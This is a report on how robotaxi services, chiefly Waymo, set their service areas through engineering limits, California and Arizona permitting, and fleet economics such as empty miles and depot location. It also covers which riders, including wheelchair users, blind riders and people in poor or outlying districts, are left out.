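# Robotaxi service areas and the riders they leave out

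## Robotaxi service areas and the riders they can leave out

A robotaxi is a car without a human driver that the public can hail by phone for a fare, much as with Uber. As of late 2026, several companies run robotaxi services in American and Chinese cities. Each company decides, within limits that regulators set, which streets its cars serve, when they run and who may book.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened to the public in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026. Its cars carry riders from Boulder Junction along the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley across to Winchester (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). Someone in Winchester with the app could ride to a shift on the Strip, but a neighbor with a heavy power wheelchair that does not fold would be left out because no car in the fleet has a ramp. Someone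 in North Las Vegas, some miles beyond Sahara Avenue, might be able to board a car without difficulty but could not book one from home.

Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a disability activist who uses a powered wheelchair, asked Nevada's transportation regulator on August 26 to halt Waymo's rollout, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). Nevada law requires driverless-car companies to provide an accessible vehicle to any passenger who requests one. Most companies contract with human-driven services for this, but Waymo had no such contract in the state. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company would comply with the applicable requirements, and Waymo opened to the public 19 days after Brickl's request.

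### Terms

The terms for a robotaxi's limits are easy to confuse. An automated driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the roads, speeds, weather and times in which its engineers designed it to work. A system designed for dry city streets is outside its ODD in a snowstorm, even on a street that is on its map. The *approved area* is the territory in which regulators allow a company to carry passengers. In August 2026 California cleared Waymo to operate across 18 counties, Electrek reported.

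The *service area*, or zone, is the part of the approved area where the public can book a ride, and it can be far smaller. Waymo's zones around San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego totaled roughly 500 square miles that September. A *geofence*, a digital boundary on the map that the vehicles do not cross, marks the edge of the zone. Geofences can also enclose small areas. In Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*, Eric Iwersen, transportation director of Tempe, Arizona, said that on streets with several lanes of traffic the city has to choose specific places where cars may load.

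*Deadheading* is driving without a passenger, either while waiting for a request or on the way to a pickup. It made up about 44 percent of Waymo's miles in September 2025, according to the company's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger service by driverless cars there. A *ride-hailing company*, such as Uber or Lyft, matches riders with human drivers. California law calls it a transportation network company (TNC). Some of these companies now also dispatch robotaxis.

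A *wheelchair-accessible vehicle* (WAV) has a ramp or lift so that a person can enter and ride while seated in a wheelchair. A typical WAV is a minivan with a lowered floor and a fold-out ramp. An ordinary sedan with trunk space for a folded wheelchair is not a WAV, although it may work for someone who can move from the wheelchair to the car seat.

Two more terms describe how fairly a service reaches people. *Spatial equity* is how evenly service or access is spread across places, and *social equity* is how evenly it is spread across groups, such as income groups. For example, a zone that covers every district of a city does well on spatial equity, but it does badly on social equity if half the residents can't afford the fare. A zone that covers only half the city does worse on spatial equity, but it may still have the same mix of rich and poor residents as the whole city.

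*Universal service* is a duty to serve everyone in a territory on similar terms, including customers who cost more to serve. For example, mailing a letter to a remote farm takes the same stamp as mailing one across town. A *cross-subsidy* often covers the extra cost, using profit from customers who are cheaper to serve.

### Operators and cities in late 2026

Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has grown quickly. It ran driverless cars in five cities in November 2025, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are spreading across the U.S.* Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the count at 14 on September 1, 2026, and Las Vegas became the 15th city two weeks later. Herger counts San José separately from San Francisco, which brings the total to 16. In Detroit, the cars have driven downtown without anyone at the wheel since October, but *Driverless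 cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) described this as a test phase.

Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes to itself. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relayed a breakdown by Bloomberg as of September 1:

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
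| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

Houston's city limits enclose about 640 square miles, so the zone there covers less than a tenth of the city, even before counting its suburbs. Fleet density also differs between zones. Los Angeles had roughly seven cars per square mile and Houston about one, and fewer cars per square mile means longer waits.

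Other companies are smaller but no longer marginal. Tesla runs cars without a safety supervisor on board in five Texas cities and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but still uses one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Amazon's Zoox has sold rides in Las Vegas since August 2026. In the latest launch, also in Las Vegas, Hyundai-owned Motional began fully driverless trips for Uber customers on December 2 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

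In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which began a commercial pilot in Beijing in July 2022. Wuhan and Chongqing allowed pilots weeks later. Apollo Go's main domestic rivals are Pony.ai and WeRide, both based in Guangzhou. WeRide also holds driverless permits abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and France. Waymo plans to enter London, Tokyo and Munich, according to Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*.

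Most Waymo riders book through the company's own app, but in Austin and Atlanta they book through Uber. Customers there can set a preference for a robotaxi, though Axios noted that they may wait longer for one because there are few. Uber may also match its Las Vegas customers with a Motional car.

Waymo usually opens a new city in stages. It collects names on an interest list, gradually admits people from it, and some months later lets in anyone who downloads the app. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people rode during an invitation stage of about six months before the service opened to everyone on August 4, according to that day's post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

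### Four ways to be left out

Robotaxi services most visibly leave out people who live outside the service area. Both ends of a trip have to lie inside the area, so people who live there also can't use the service to reach a job, school or doctor beyond it. Whole regions have no service. Wei Li, a professor of urban planning at Texas A&M University, told Planning Magazine that the United States has over 18,000 towns of fewer than 50,000 people that neither conventional transit nor driverless cars serve, and that the industry "has largely ignored them."

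Someone inside the service area can still need a ride when service is off. During a large power outage in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections because they could not respond to blinking red lights. People who had planned to ride home in one had to find another way. Bad weather or a company's decision to suspend service can have the same effect. This is a nuisance for occasional riders but a bigger problem for people who have given up other ways of getting around.

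A third group cannot pay the fare or cannot hold an account. A person without a smartphone cannot run the app, and in a newly opened city even a willing customer with money may be put on a waiting list. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that when Denver opened, Waymo offered rides to selected people who had the app and added others on a rolling basis. The waiting list eventually ends, but high fares and the need for a phone may persist.

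Finally, some people may be unable to board. According to Streetsblog USA, no car on the market both meets Waymo's specifications and admits a wheelchair. Zoox designed its own vehicle, but it cannot take wheelchairs either. The alternative for a power-wheelchair user is usually a van with a human driver, which may cost more and take longer to arrive. Blind riders can board, but finding the car and the right door without help is harder for them than for sighted riders.

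One person can face several of these obstacles at once, and removing one leaves the others in place. If Waymo extended its Las Vegas zone north, the cousin in North Las Vegas could ride but the neighbor in the wheelchair still could not, and a lower fare would help neither of them.

### What companies and critics disagree about

Companies respond to complaints about service boundaries by pointing to how fast their zones expand, and the record supports them. Waymo (2023) reported a Phoenix zone of 180 square miles, nearly four times its original size, and by September 2026 it had almost doubled again. In August 2024, the San Francisco zone covered 55 square miles and the Los Angeles zone 79 (Waymo, 2024). Two years later, San Francisco's zone was six times as large, while Los Angeles's had grown by about half.

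Their other argument is that driverless cars do most for people who cannot drive. Waymo's *How Autonomous Driving Could Progress Mobility Equity* extends this to poor neighborhoods, citing an estimate that up to 4.5 million people in 52 American cities live in "transit deserts," where residents need more transportation than they have. The essay proposes that robotaxis could carry them to the nearest bus or train stop, but it does not commit Waymo to serving any particular neighborhood.

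The evidence that robotaxis help blind riders is stronger, because it comes from the riders themselves. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who travels with a guide dog, told a hearing in Washington, DC in July 2026 that a first robotaxi ride in Phoenix felt like freedom. Human drivers often refuse to take guide dogs. In a survey cited in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), 73 percent of ride-hailing customers with guide dogs reported dropped trips. A June 2026 report by the American Foundation for the Blind found that 47 percent of blind and low-vision respondents called the development of driverless cars "extremely important," compared with 12 percent of sighted people. However, only 49 percent of the blind and low-vision respondents who had ridden in one called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of non-disabled riders.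 Many blind people want these cars even though the rides are less accessible to them, which suggests that their other options are poor.

Critics accept that robotaxi service has grown but say it has grown where people have money. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada grants that the cars can give more independence to "affluent non-drivers" but thinks the industry exaggerates how affordable they will be. A service area can multiply in size and still leave out the same poor districts, so square miles alone can't show whether the critics are right. Waymo said of Los Angeles in 2024 that it was matching its supply of vehicles to rider demand. That makes business sense, but demand in an app comes from people who can pay.

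Even when a service area grows quickly, the last people it reaches may wait years. Phoenix has had public driverless rides since 2020, so a resident near the edge of the current zone may have waited most of six years. Wheelchair users also need a vehicle they can enter, which a larger service area does not provide. Kagan-Kans estimates that designing and building one would take a few years even if the companies started today.

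It matters a lot whether robotaxis make the people they leave out worse off. If robotaxis only add an option, those people have to wait for service but lose nothing they already have. Wheelchair users in Washington fear they will end up worse off because they think this has happened to them before. The city required a share of traditional taxis to be accessible but did not ask the same of Uber and Lyft, and accessible taxi service deteriorated over a decade as customers moved to the apps. Streetsblog USA similarly argues that if robotaxis take passengers from buses and trains, which wheelchair users can board, transit agencies will lose fares that help pay for accessible service.

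Some wheelchair users in Washington want the city to keep robotaxis out until an accessible one is ready. Blind residents at the same hearing wanted them as soon as possible, and one of them, Olivia Norman, put the refusal rate from Uber and Lyft drivers at around 50 percent. A delay would protect the wheelchair users' bargaining power but leave blind residents dependent on those drivers for several more years. The council was considering a bill to allow robotaxis from 2028 and postponed its decision until the new year.

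## How safety limits and permits set the outer boundary

Washington has so far kept robotaxis out by not passing a law allowing them. Where they are allowed, the service area depends first on which roads engineers find the car can handle and then, in some states, on where regulators let it carry passengers.

### From an unserved district to an empty driver's seat

Before Waymo offers service in a new district, people drive its cars through the streets while cameras and lasers record the lane lines, curbs, crosswalks and traffic signals. The company builds a detailed map from these recordings, and its driverless cars compare the map with what their sensors pick up. A quiet, easy road can be off limits because nobody has mapped it yet.

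Next the cars drive themselves while an employee sits ready to take over. Local difficulties appear at this stage, such as steep hills and streetcar tracks in San Francisco or snow in Denver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) described Waymo's approach as closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Engineers use the results for *validation*, which means gathering evidence that the system drives well enough throughout its ODD. Suppose it can handle a whole district except for one five-way junction. The engineers can keep the district closed until they solve the problem, or they can exclude the junction from the geofence and open the rest. The second option is faster but leaves a small hole in the service area.

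Once the company is satisfied, it takes the employee out of the driver's seat. Its own staff usually ride first and the public later.

### Two permits in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. A company has to get the DMV's permit first.

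The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, for testing without one and for *deployment*, which means offering the cars to the public. A company with a permit to test with a driver may do so anywhere in the state, so it can map a new district and run supervised cars there without asking again. To deploy, it has to specify in its application an operational design domain (ODD), the places and conditions in which the cars are designed to drive themselves. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. To add territory later, the company has to amend the application and wait for another approval.

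The ODD that regulators approve is fairly coarse. When Waymo first asked to charge for driverless rides, its ODD covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, at any hour, including in rain and fog, according to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*. That was wide enough to include freeways. The CPUC approved the service in August 2023, but Waymo did not take public riders onto freeways until November 2025.

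The CPUC licenses the passenger service under its rules for charter-party carriers, the category that covers limousines. Companies carry passengers for free in its pilot programs and can charge fares in its deployment programs. To charge for rides with no driver, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan explains, among other things, how riders will find the right car, get in and out safely and reach a person for help during the ride. It also has to work for riders with limited mobility or impaired vision. The CPUC has goals for equity and accessibility as well, but the safety plan covers how a company treats its passengers and doesn't affect which neighborhoods they come from.

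The commissioners themselves vote on a company's first application for paid driverless service. Later expansions usually go to staff, who check whether the updated safety plan meets the existing rules. Waymo has been through the process four times, on dates that the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records:

| Territory | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days |
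|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Most of the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California to the Mexican border | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

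The last round took longer partly because staff came back in May to ask how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and what it does for riders during a major disruption.

In 2025 the DMV had approved only three manufacturers for deployment, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2025): Waymo, the delivery company Nuro, and Mercedes-Benz, which sells cars with limited self-driving to private buyers. Tesla operates its Bay Area cars without a DMV deployment permit because a person sits in the driver's seat. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a CPUC official, said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," Electrek reported. California does not approve an operational design domain (ODD) for that kind of service.

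### Arizona's lighter rules

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 state law, a company that wants to run driverless cars files a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with them, along with a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and will stop safely if the system fails. The state does not approve a map of where the cars will run. Waymo charges for rides in Arizona under the same kind of permit as Uber and Lyft, whereas California has separate rules for driverless services.

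In practice, Waymo can extend its Phoenix zone into the next suburb when it judges that the cars are ready. In California, the DMV approved the latest expansion on November 21, 2025, and the CPUC approved it almost nine months later. Waymo took about ten weeks of that time to file with the CPUC.

Arizona officials can still step in once cars are on the road. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, the governor suspended the company's testing in the state within days.

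Arizona's lighter rules have not produced a service that covers everyone. Waymo's Phoenix zone is hardly larger than the one around San Francisco, although paid driverless rides began about three years earlier in Phoenix. Two cities are a small sample, and Waymo may have put more effort into San Francisco because it is close to its headquarters. But greater Phoenix has over 1,000 square miles of built-up area, and roughly two-thirds of it has no service. Permits can't explain that gap, because no state agency is blocking expansion.

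### The August 2026 approval

The CPUC's August 14 decision allowed Waymo to carry paying riders across most of the Bay Area, in Sacramento, and in Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The company did not plan to serve this whole area soon, and said that expansion would be "gradual and guided by our safety framework," according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reported that San Diego would come first, while Waymo continued validating its technology in Sacramento.

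San Diego opened less than three weeks after the approval. Sacramento was still waiting in mid-November, as Waymo had added no city since Las Vegas, so people there lived in an approved area without service. The order of the steps can also vary. In Sacramento, both agencies gave permission before Waymo had finished its own validation.

The approval does not require Waymo to open any of this territory by any date. CPUC staff considered only whether the updated safety plan met the rules. They received 29 letters of support, including letters from the National Federation of the Blind of California and United Way Bay Area. Some of the letters mentioned benefits for lower-income people, but those benefits depend on where Waymo decides to run its cars.

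Two protests came from San Diego. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, feared that stalled cars would block its tracks, as Waymo cars had blocked San Francisco streets during the 2025 power outage. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether driverless service comes to them. The second protest, from the system's taxicab advisory committee, warned of lost jobs. Staff rejected both because the CPUC does not let people use this procedure to reopen settled policy. Waymo had argued that the CPUC considered a local veto years earlier and turned it down to avoid a patchwork of rules.

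San Diego cannot use the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) protest procedure to keep Waymo out, and a city that wants robotaxis in a neglected district cannot use it to get them there. A protest that a service area omits a poor neighborhood would probably also fail. The CPUC's rules do allow protests against a "discriminatory" request, and a lawyer might try to stretch that to cover a service map. The CPUC's open rulemaking on driverless cars is a more promising place to argue, because the commission can change the policy itself there.

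### When the DMV takes roads back

California's DMV can shrink the approved area. In October 2023 it suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which then withdrew its service from the state. Under rules adopted by April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions instead of suspending its permit, Sierra Daily News reported.

Waymo received the narrower kind of restriction on November 11, when the DMV barred its cars from California freeways. On November 5, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway driving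 an "imminent hazard to public safety." *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the restriction also covers Waymo's driverless-testing permit, so the company cannot test on those freeways with an empty driver's seat.

After California's ban, Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips, and it pulled its cars off freeways everywhere else. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. The pause didn't shrink any service area, but it made long trips slower. A rider can still book a car in San José, but a trip to San Francisco now involves dozens of miles on streets with traffic lights.

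### The Track 1A decision

On September 4, 2026, CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker proposed changes to the state's rules on ODDs and airports. The CPUC already publishes the ODDs of paid driverless services. The proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would extend this to free driverless pilots and paid services with a safety driver. Each company would submit a map, a list of cities and counties, and the hours, road types, weather and speeds in its ODD. It would have one business day to send an update after the DMV approved a change.

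Tesla objected that ODDs contain trade secrets, and Waymo and Zoox thought the DMV's own records were enough. Agencies in Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco wanted more openness. Baker's answer was to publish the broad limits and keep the underlying engineering private. Even so, a Sacramento resident who checked the published map would find the city inside the boundary but have no robotaxi to book.

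Another dispute concerned the *30-day attestation*, a company's statement that its cars have driven on California roads for at least 30 days before carrying passengers. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation wanted a new one whenever a company made certain changes to its ODD, such as adding freeways. San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted one for changes that materially affect passenger safety plans. Waymo replied that the 30 days were meant to give a new fleet some experience, which an operating company already has. Baker agreed with Waymo and proposed not requiring companies to repeat the attestation just because their ODD had changed.

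The freeway incidents two months later are weak evidence for Los Angeles's proposal. Waymo had been carrying the public on freeways for about a year by then, with an interruption, and the cars still drove into a closed work zone. Another 30 days at the start would hardly have prevented that. A requirement to demonstrate particular skills, such as recognizing a lane closure, might have helped more.

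An approved service area can still exclude airports, because each airport decides whether to admit robotaxis. The CPUC's free pilot programs did not let companies such as Zoox serve airports without a driver, and Baker proposed to allow it. Under the proposal, a company going driverless at its first airport would send the CPUC the airport's written permission, show that its ODD covered the airport's roads, add airport risks to its safety plan and wait for written approval from CPUC staff. For later airports, it could simply attest that its existing plan covered the risks. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted stronger limits, up to a ban on terminal access.

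In early December the commissioners voted 5–0 to allow the airport service. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the CPUC dropped the requirement for its own approval, apparently the staff approval in the September proposal. Companies still need a permit and the airport's agreement. Airports therefore have the local veto that San Diego's transit agency asked for and did not get.

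### Do safety statistics reward leaving hard roads out?

Robotaxi companies advertise low crash rates. If adding difficult roads raises a company's crash rate, the company has a reason to leave those roads out, even where its cars would make them safer.

Suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles on fairly easy roads and have 1 crash per million miles, or 100 crashes. The company then adds 10 million miles in a district with fast, badly lit streets, where its cars have 3 crashes per million miles, or 30 more. It now has 130 crashes in 110 million miles, or about 1.18 per million, an 18 percent increase that would make it look more dangerous in a headline. But human drivers on the new roads would have had 6 crashes per million miles, or 60 in all, so if the cars replaced human driving, the expansion prevented 30 crashes.

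The usual reply is that serious crash studies do not compare raw rates. They compare the cars with human drivers in the same places. Suppose that people on the easier roads crash 4 times per million miles. The full comparison is then:

| | Million miles | Company's crashes | Human crashes over the same miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier roads | 100 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Harder roads | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
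| Both | 110 | 130 | 460 | 72% |

With a matched benchmark, the company no longer looks more dangerous when it adds harder roads, but its headline figure still falls from 75 to 72 percent because its advantage over human drivers is smaller there. That leaves a weaker incentive to avoid hard roads. A company that cared only about its percentage would add a hard road only if its cars beat people there by more than 75 percent. Counting the crashes prevented avoids this problem, because that number rises from 300 to 330 when the harder roads are added.

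In August 2026 Waymo said that its cars had been in an estimated 94 percent fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, Maxwell reported. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo explained how the company builds its human benchmark. They started with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets and corrected for the many less serious crashes that people never report to the police. Then they weighted the human crash rate by location, so if Waymo's cars did a large share of their driving downtown, the human crash rate there counted for a large share of the benchmark.

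Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas addresses the cruder complaint that Waymo looks safe only because it picks easy neighborhoods. It does not account for route choices within those areas. When a car goes around the block to avoid a difficult left turn, the comparison treats its miles as equivalent to those of human drivers who make the turn. These detours may be good driving, but they also avoid hard roads.

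The method also can't show how the cars would do on roads they have never driven. A street with no Waymo miles has no weight in the benchmark and adds no crashes to the total, so leaving it out doesn't hurt the company's statistics. The 94 percent figure doesn't show that Waymo would be 94 percent safer than human drivers in a district outside its zones, or that the cars would be unsafe there. Serious crashes are rare enough that a company would need many millions of miles in a new kind of place to measure its safety there reliably. Where poorer districts have more fast, badly lit streets, as in many American cities, the uncertainty is greatest for the people who might gain most.

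Individual incidents are probably a stronger reason than crash rates to avoid hard roads. California's DMV does not require a company to meet a particular crash rate, and in November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents that would barely change one. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site caused no injuries or collisions. A single video of a car passing the police can also harm a company's reputation more than a small change in its crash rate. After the California order, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also left the freeways in markets the order did not cover.

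## How profit decides which neighborhoods are served first

In Arizona, Waymo can extend its service area without asking a state agency, yet its cars cover only about a third of greater Phoenix. A company still needs cars to serve a new neighborhood, and a car waiting for riders there can't earn money elsewhere.

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Smith and Wansley (2026) use two principles to explain where companies will send their cars. A company that wants to maximize profit will look for the most opportunities to carry paying passengers, and it will minimize deadheading, or driving without a passenger. Busy districts help with both. The next rider is usually close by when a trip ends downtown, but after a trip to the outskirts, the car may wait a long time or drive back empty. Parking usually costs less than driving empty, because a parked car only takes up space, while a moving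 one adds to the bills for charging, cleaning, maintenance and insurance. Where few people ask for rides, the company may do better to leave spare cars at the depot.

Uber and Lyft also earn more in busy places, but their drivers pay for their own cars and empty miles. A driver who lives on the edge of a city has a reason to accept a trip toward home at the end of the day. In the fall of 2016, Lyft's drivers reached census tracts that were home to 99.8 percent of Los Angeles County's population, according to Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer*, though cars may have been rare in some of those tracts. Ten years later, Waymo's Los Angeles zone covers only about 3 percent of the county's area.

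### What an empty mile costs

An invented example shows how the two principles work together. Suppose a trip pays $12 and carries the passenger 4 miles. The car costs $1.20 a mile to run, with or without a passenger, and averages 15 miles per hour. The city has three districts that differ only in how far a car drives empty for each paid trip:

| District | Empty miles per trip | Total miles | Running cost | Profit per trip | Time per trip | Profit per vehicle-hour |
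|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 2 | 6 | $7.20 | $4.80 | 24 minutes | $12.00 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | $9.60 | $2.40 | 32 minutes | $4.50 |
| Outer | 6 | 10 | $12.00 | $0 | 40 minutes | $0 |

If a robotaxi drives 4 miles without a passenger for each trip instead of 2, the profit on that trip halves. Its profit per hour falls by more than 60 percent because it also completes fewer trips.

Suppose the company has 100 cars, and the center has enough riders to keep 150 busy. A car would make a profit of $4.50 an hour in the middle district and $12 in the center, so moving one out of the center would cost the company $7.50 an hour. The company therefore leaves the middle district without service, even though service there would be profitable. If it had 200 cars, it would put 150 in the center and 50 in the middle district. The outer district would get none at any fleet size unless profits from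 the center subsidized it.

Higher fares could change this. A car would earn as much per hour in the middle district as in the center if the same 4-mile trip cost riders $16. In the outer district, the trip would have to cost $20.

The example assumes that a district fills up all at once. In practice, as a company adds cars to the center, each one waits a little longer for its next rider, so the company starts sending some of them elsewhere before the center is full. The example also treats the districts as separate, although many people want to travel between them. Since a trip has to start and end inside the zone, a zone of 10 neighborhoods offers 100 combinations of starting point and destination, counting trips within a neighborhood. An eleventh neighborhood brings the total to 121, and 10 of the 21 new combinations are trips from the old neighborhoods to the new one.

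This second effect may explain why Waymo spreads its cars so widely. Its Los Angeles zone has about five times as many cars per square mile as its Phoenix zone. A company that cared only about keeping each car busy this month might have moved some of the Phoenix cars to Los Angeles. Waymo may also accept lower profits for a while to win customers or gain experience on suburban roads. The two principles therefore predict which neighborhoods come first better than they predict exactly where a zone ends.

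### Empty miles in California

California is the best place to check how much robotaxis drive empty, because companies there have to report their mileage. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) uses Waymo's quarterly reports to the CPUC covering August 2023, the first month of paid driverless rides, through December 2025. The reports separate miles driven while repositioning or waiting for a request, miles driven to a pickup, and miles driven with a passenger. Abdelhalim counted the first two as deadheading.

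Over those 29 months, Waymo's cars made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles in California. They carried a passenger for 53.6 percent of those miles and drove the remaining 40 million or so empty.

The company became more efficient as it grew. The share of miles driven with a passenger on board rose from 36 percent in the first month to between 55 and 57 percent by mid-2025, where it stayed. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to about 2.8. By the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between passengers, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The share of miles spent driving to pickups fell slowly and steadily, which Abdelhalim attributes to a larger fleet and more riders. The share spent repositioning or waiting went up and down without a trend.

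In the invented example, cars have a passenger for 67 percent of their miles in the center and 50 percent in the middle district. Waymo's average in late 2025 falls between those two figures. That average could easily include downtown streets where the share is much higher and suburbs where it is lower.

From mid-2025 the average paid trip became longer, probably because Waymo had moved into lower-density suburbs and begun using freeways. Longer trips should raise the share of miles driven with a passenger, since they spread the drive to the pickup over more paid miles. But that share barely changed, so empty miles per trip must have risen by nearly the same proportion as trip length. One would expect this if suburban pickups are farther apart, or if cars often return from the suburbs empty.

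Residents and city officials can't use the public reports to check a company's claim that serving a neighborhood would lose money. Companies have claimed confidentiality for much of what they report, and the published versions are heavily redacted. The figures Abdelhalim could use were monthly totals for the whole state.

Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that human-driven ride-hailing cars, like robotaxis, drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a passenger. Unlike a ride-hailing company, a robotaxi company pays for all of its empty miles itself.

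Abdelhalim's data end almost a year before the freeway pause of November 2026. The pause probably makes suburbs less attractive to the company, because each long trip now takes a car longer.

### Do wealthy neighborhoods come first?

Smith and Wansley think robotaxi companies may start with wealthy districts, where people can pay more, but warn that the effect is complicated. Wealthy people are more likely to own a car. Once someone has paid for a car and its insurance, one more trip costs little, so a $12 robotaxi ride looks expensive by comparison. Good public transit gives people an alternative to robotaxis, but neighborhoods with frequent buses and trains may also have fewer people who own cars and would drive themselves.

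With these invented figures, density can outweigh income. If a poorer district is as dense as the center but people there will pay only $10 for the 4-mile trip, a car that drives 2 empty miles per trip makes $2.80 a trip, or $7 an hour. That is more than the $4.50 an hour it makes in the middle district at a $12 fare, so the poorer district gets cars first. But if people in the middle district are rich enough to pay $15, a car there makes a little over $10 an hour, and the middle district gets cars first.

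Robotaxi companies have the clearest financial reason to avoid neighborhoods that are both poor and spread out, because residents can't pay the higher fares that would make up for the miles driven without passengers. Poverty alone doesn't necessarily make a neighborhood unprofitable to serve. Families with small children may be harder to serve anywhere, since many keep child seats and supplies in their own cars.

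### Depots and the cost of a new city

Before its first paid trip in a new city, a robotaxi company has to pay for street mapping, enough remote staff to help cars that get stuck, and places to store, charge, clean and repair the fleet. Eno, a transportation research organization, argues that the high fixed costs of vehicles and digital infrastructure make the economics of robotaxis quite different from those of Uber and Lyft, whose drivers bring their own cars.

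Fixed costs favor large cities because a company can spread them over more trips. If running a market costs $10 million a year before any car moves, the fixed cost is $2 a trip at 5 million trips a year. At 500,000 trips, it is $20 a trip, more than the whole fare in the earlier example.

Depot location also affects which neighborhoods are worth serving. Uber drivers usually take their cars home at night and pay for the drive themselves. A robotaxi company pays for every trip to and from its depot, so it wants a depot close to its riders, but land there is expensive.

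*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) examines how a depot's location affects an electric fleet. It estimates that a Jaguar I-PACE, the car Waymo has mainly used, can run down its battery in about six hours of continuous city driving. The car may have to visit a depot several times a day, sometimes during rush hour, and each visit takes around an hour, including cleaning and safety checks.

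For a long time, Waymo's San Francisco service relied mostly on one depot on Toland Street, in the southeast of the city. Bernal Heights is nearby, while the Sunset District is on the other side of the city. Both have less demand than the Financial District. A car that finishes a trip in Bernal Heights with a low battery can recharge after a short drive, but one that finishes in the Sunset has to cross the city empty first. Two neighborhoods with similar demand can therefore differ in profit because of where the company found space for a depot.

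The researchers worked out the most profitable way to manage such a fleet, which sets a battery level for each part of the city below which a car should go back to charge. Near the depot that level is fairly high, since the trip back is short. Farther away, where fares are good, it is more profitable to keep a car working until its battery is nearly down to the safety reserve. The company should send cars with low batteries only to places near the depot and save well-charged cars for distant places with strong demand, which puts distant places with weak demand at a disadvantage.

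They tested this with 2025 records of trips by Uber, Lyft and similar services in Manhattan, an assumed fleet of 7,000 cars and one depot across the river in Queens. On Monday afternoons and evenings, the whole fleet was in use but served only 69.6 percent of demand. A larger fleet would have served more, but the extra cars would sit idle at night. Smith and Wansley likewise expect a profit-maximizing company to own fewer cars than it would need to serve everyone at rush hour.

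Afèche and colleagues found that extra depots raise profit, but each one adds much less than the one before. They expect companies to rely on a few depots, often far from the busiest districts. If so, some neighborhoods will remain a long drive from a charger even in a city with a large fleet.

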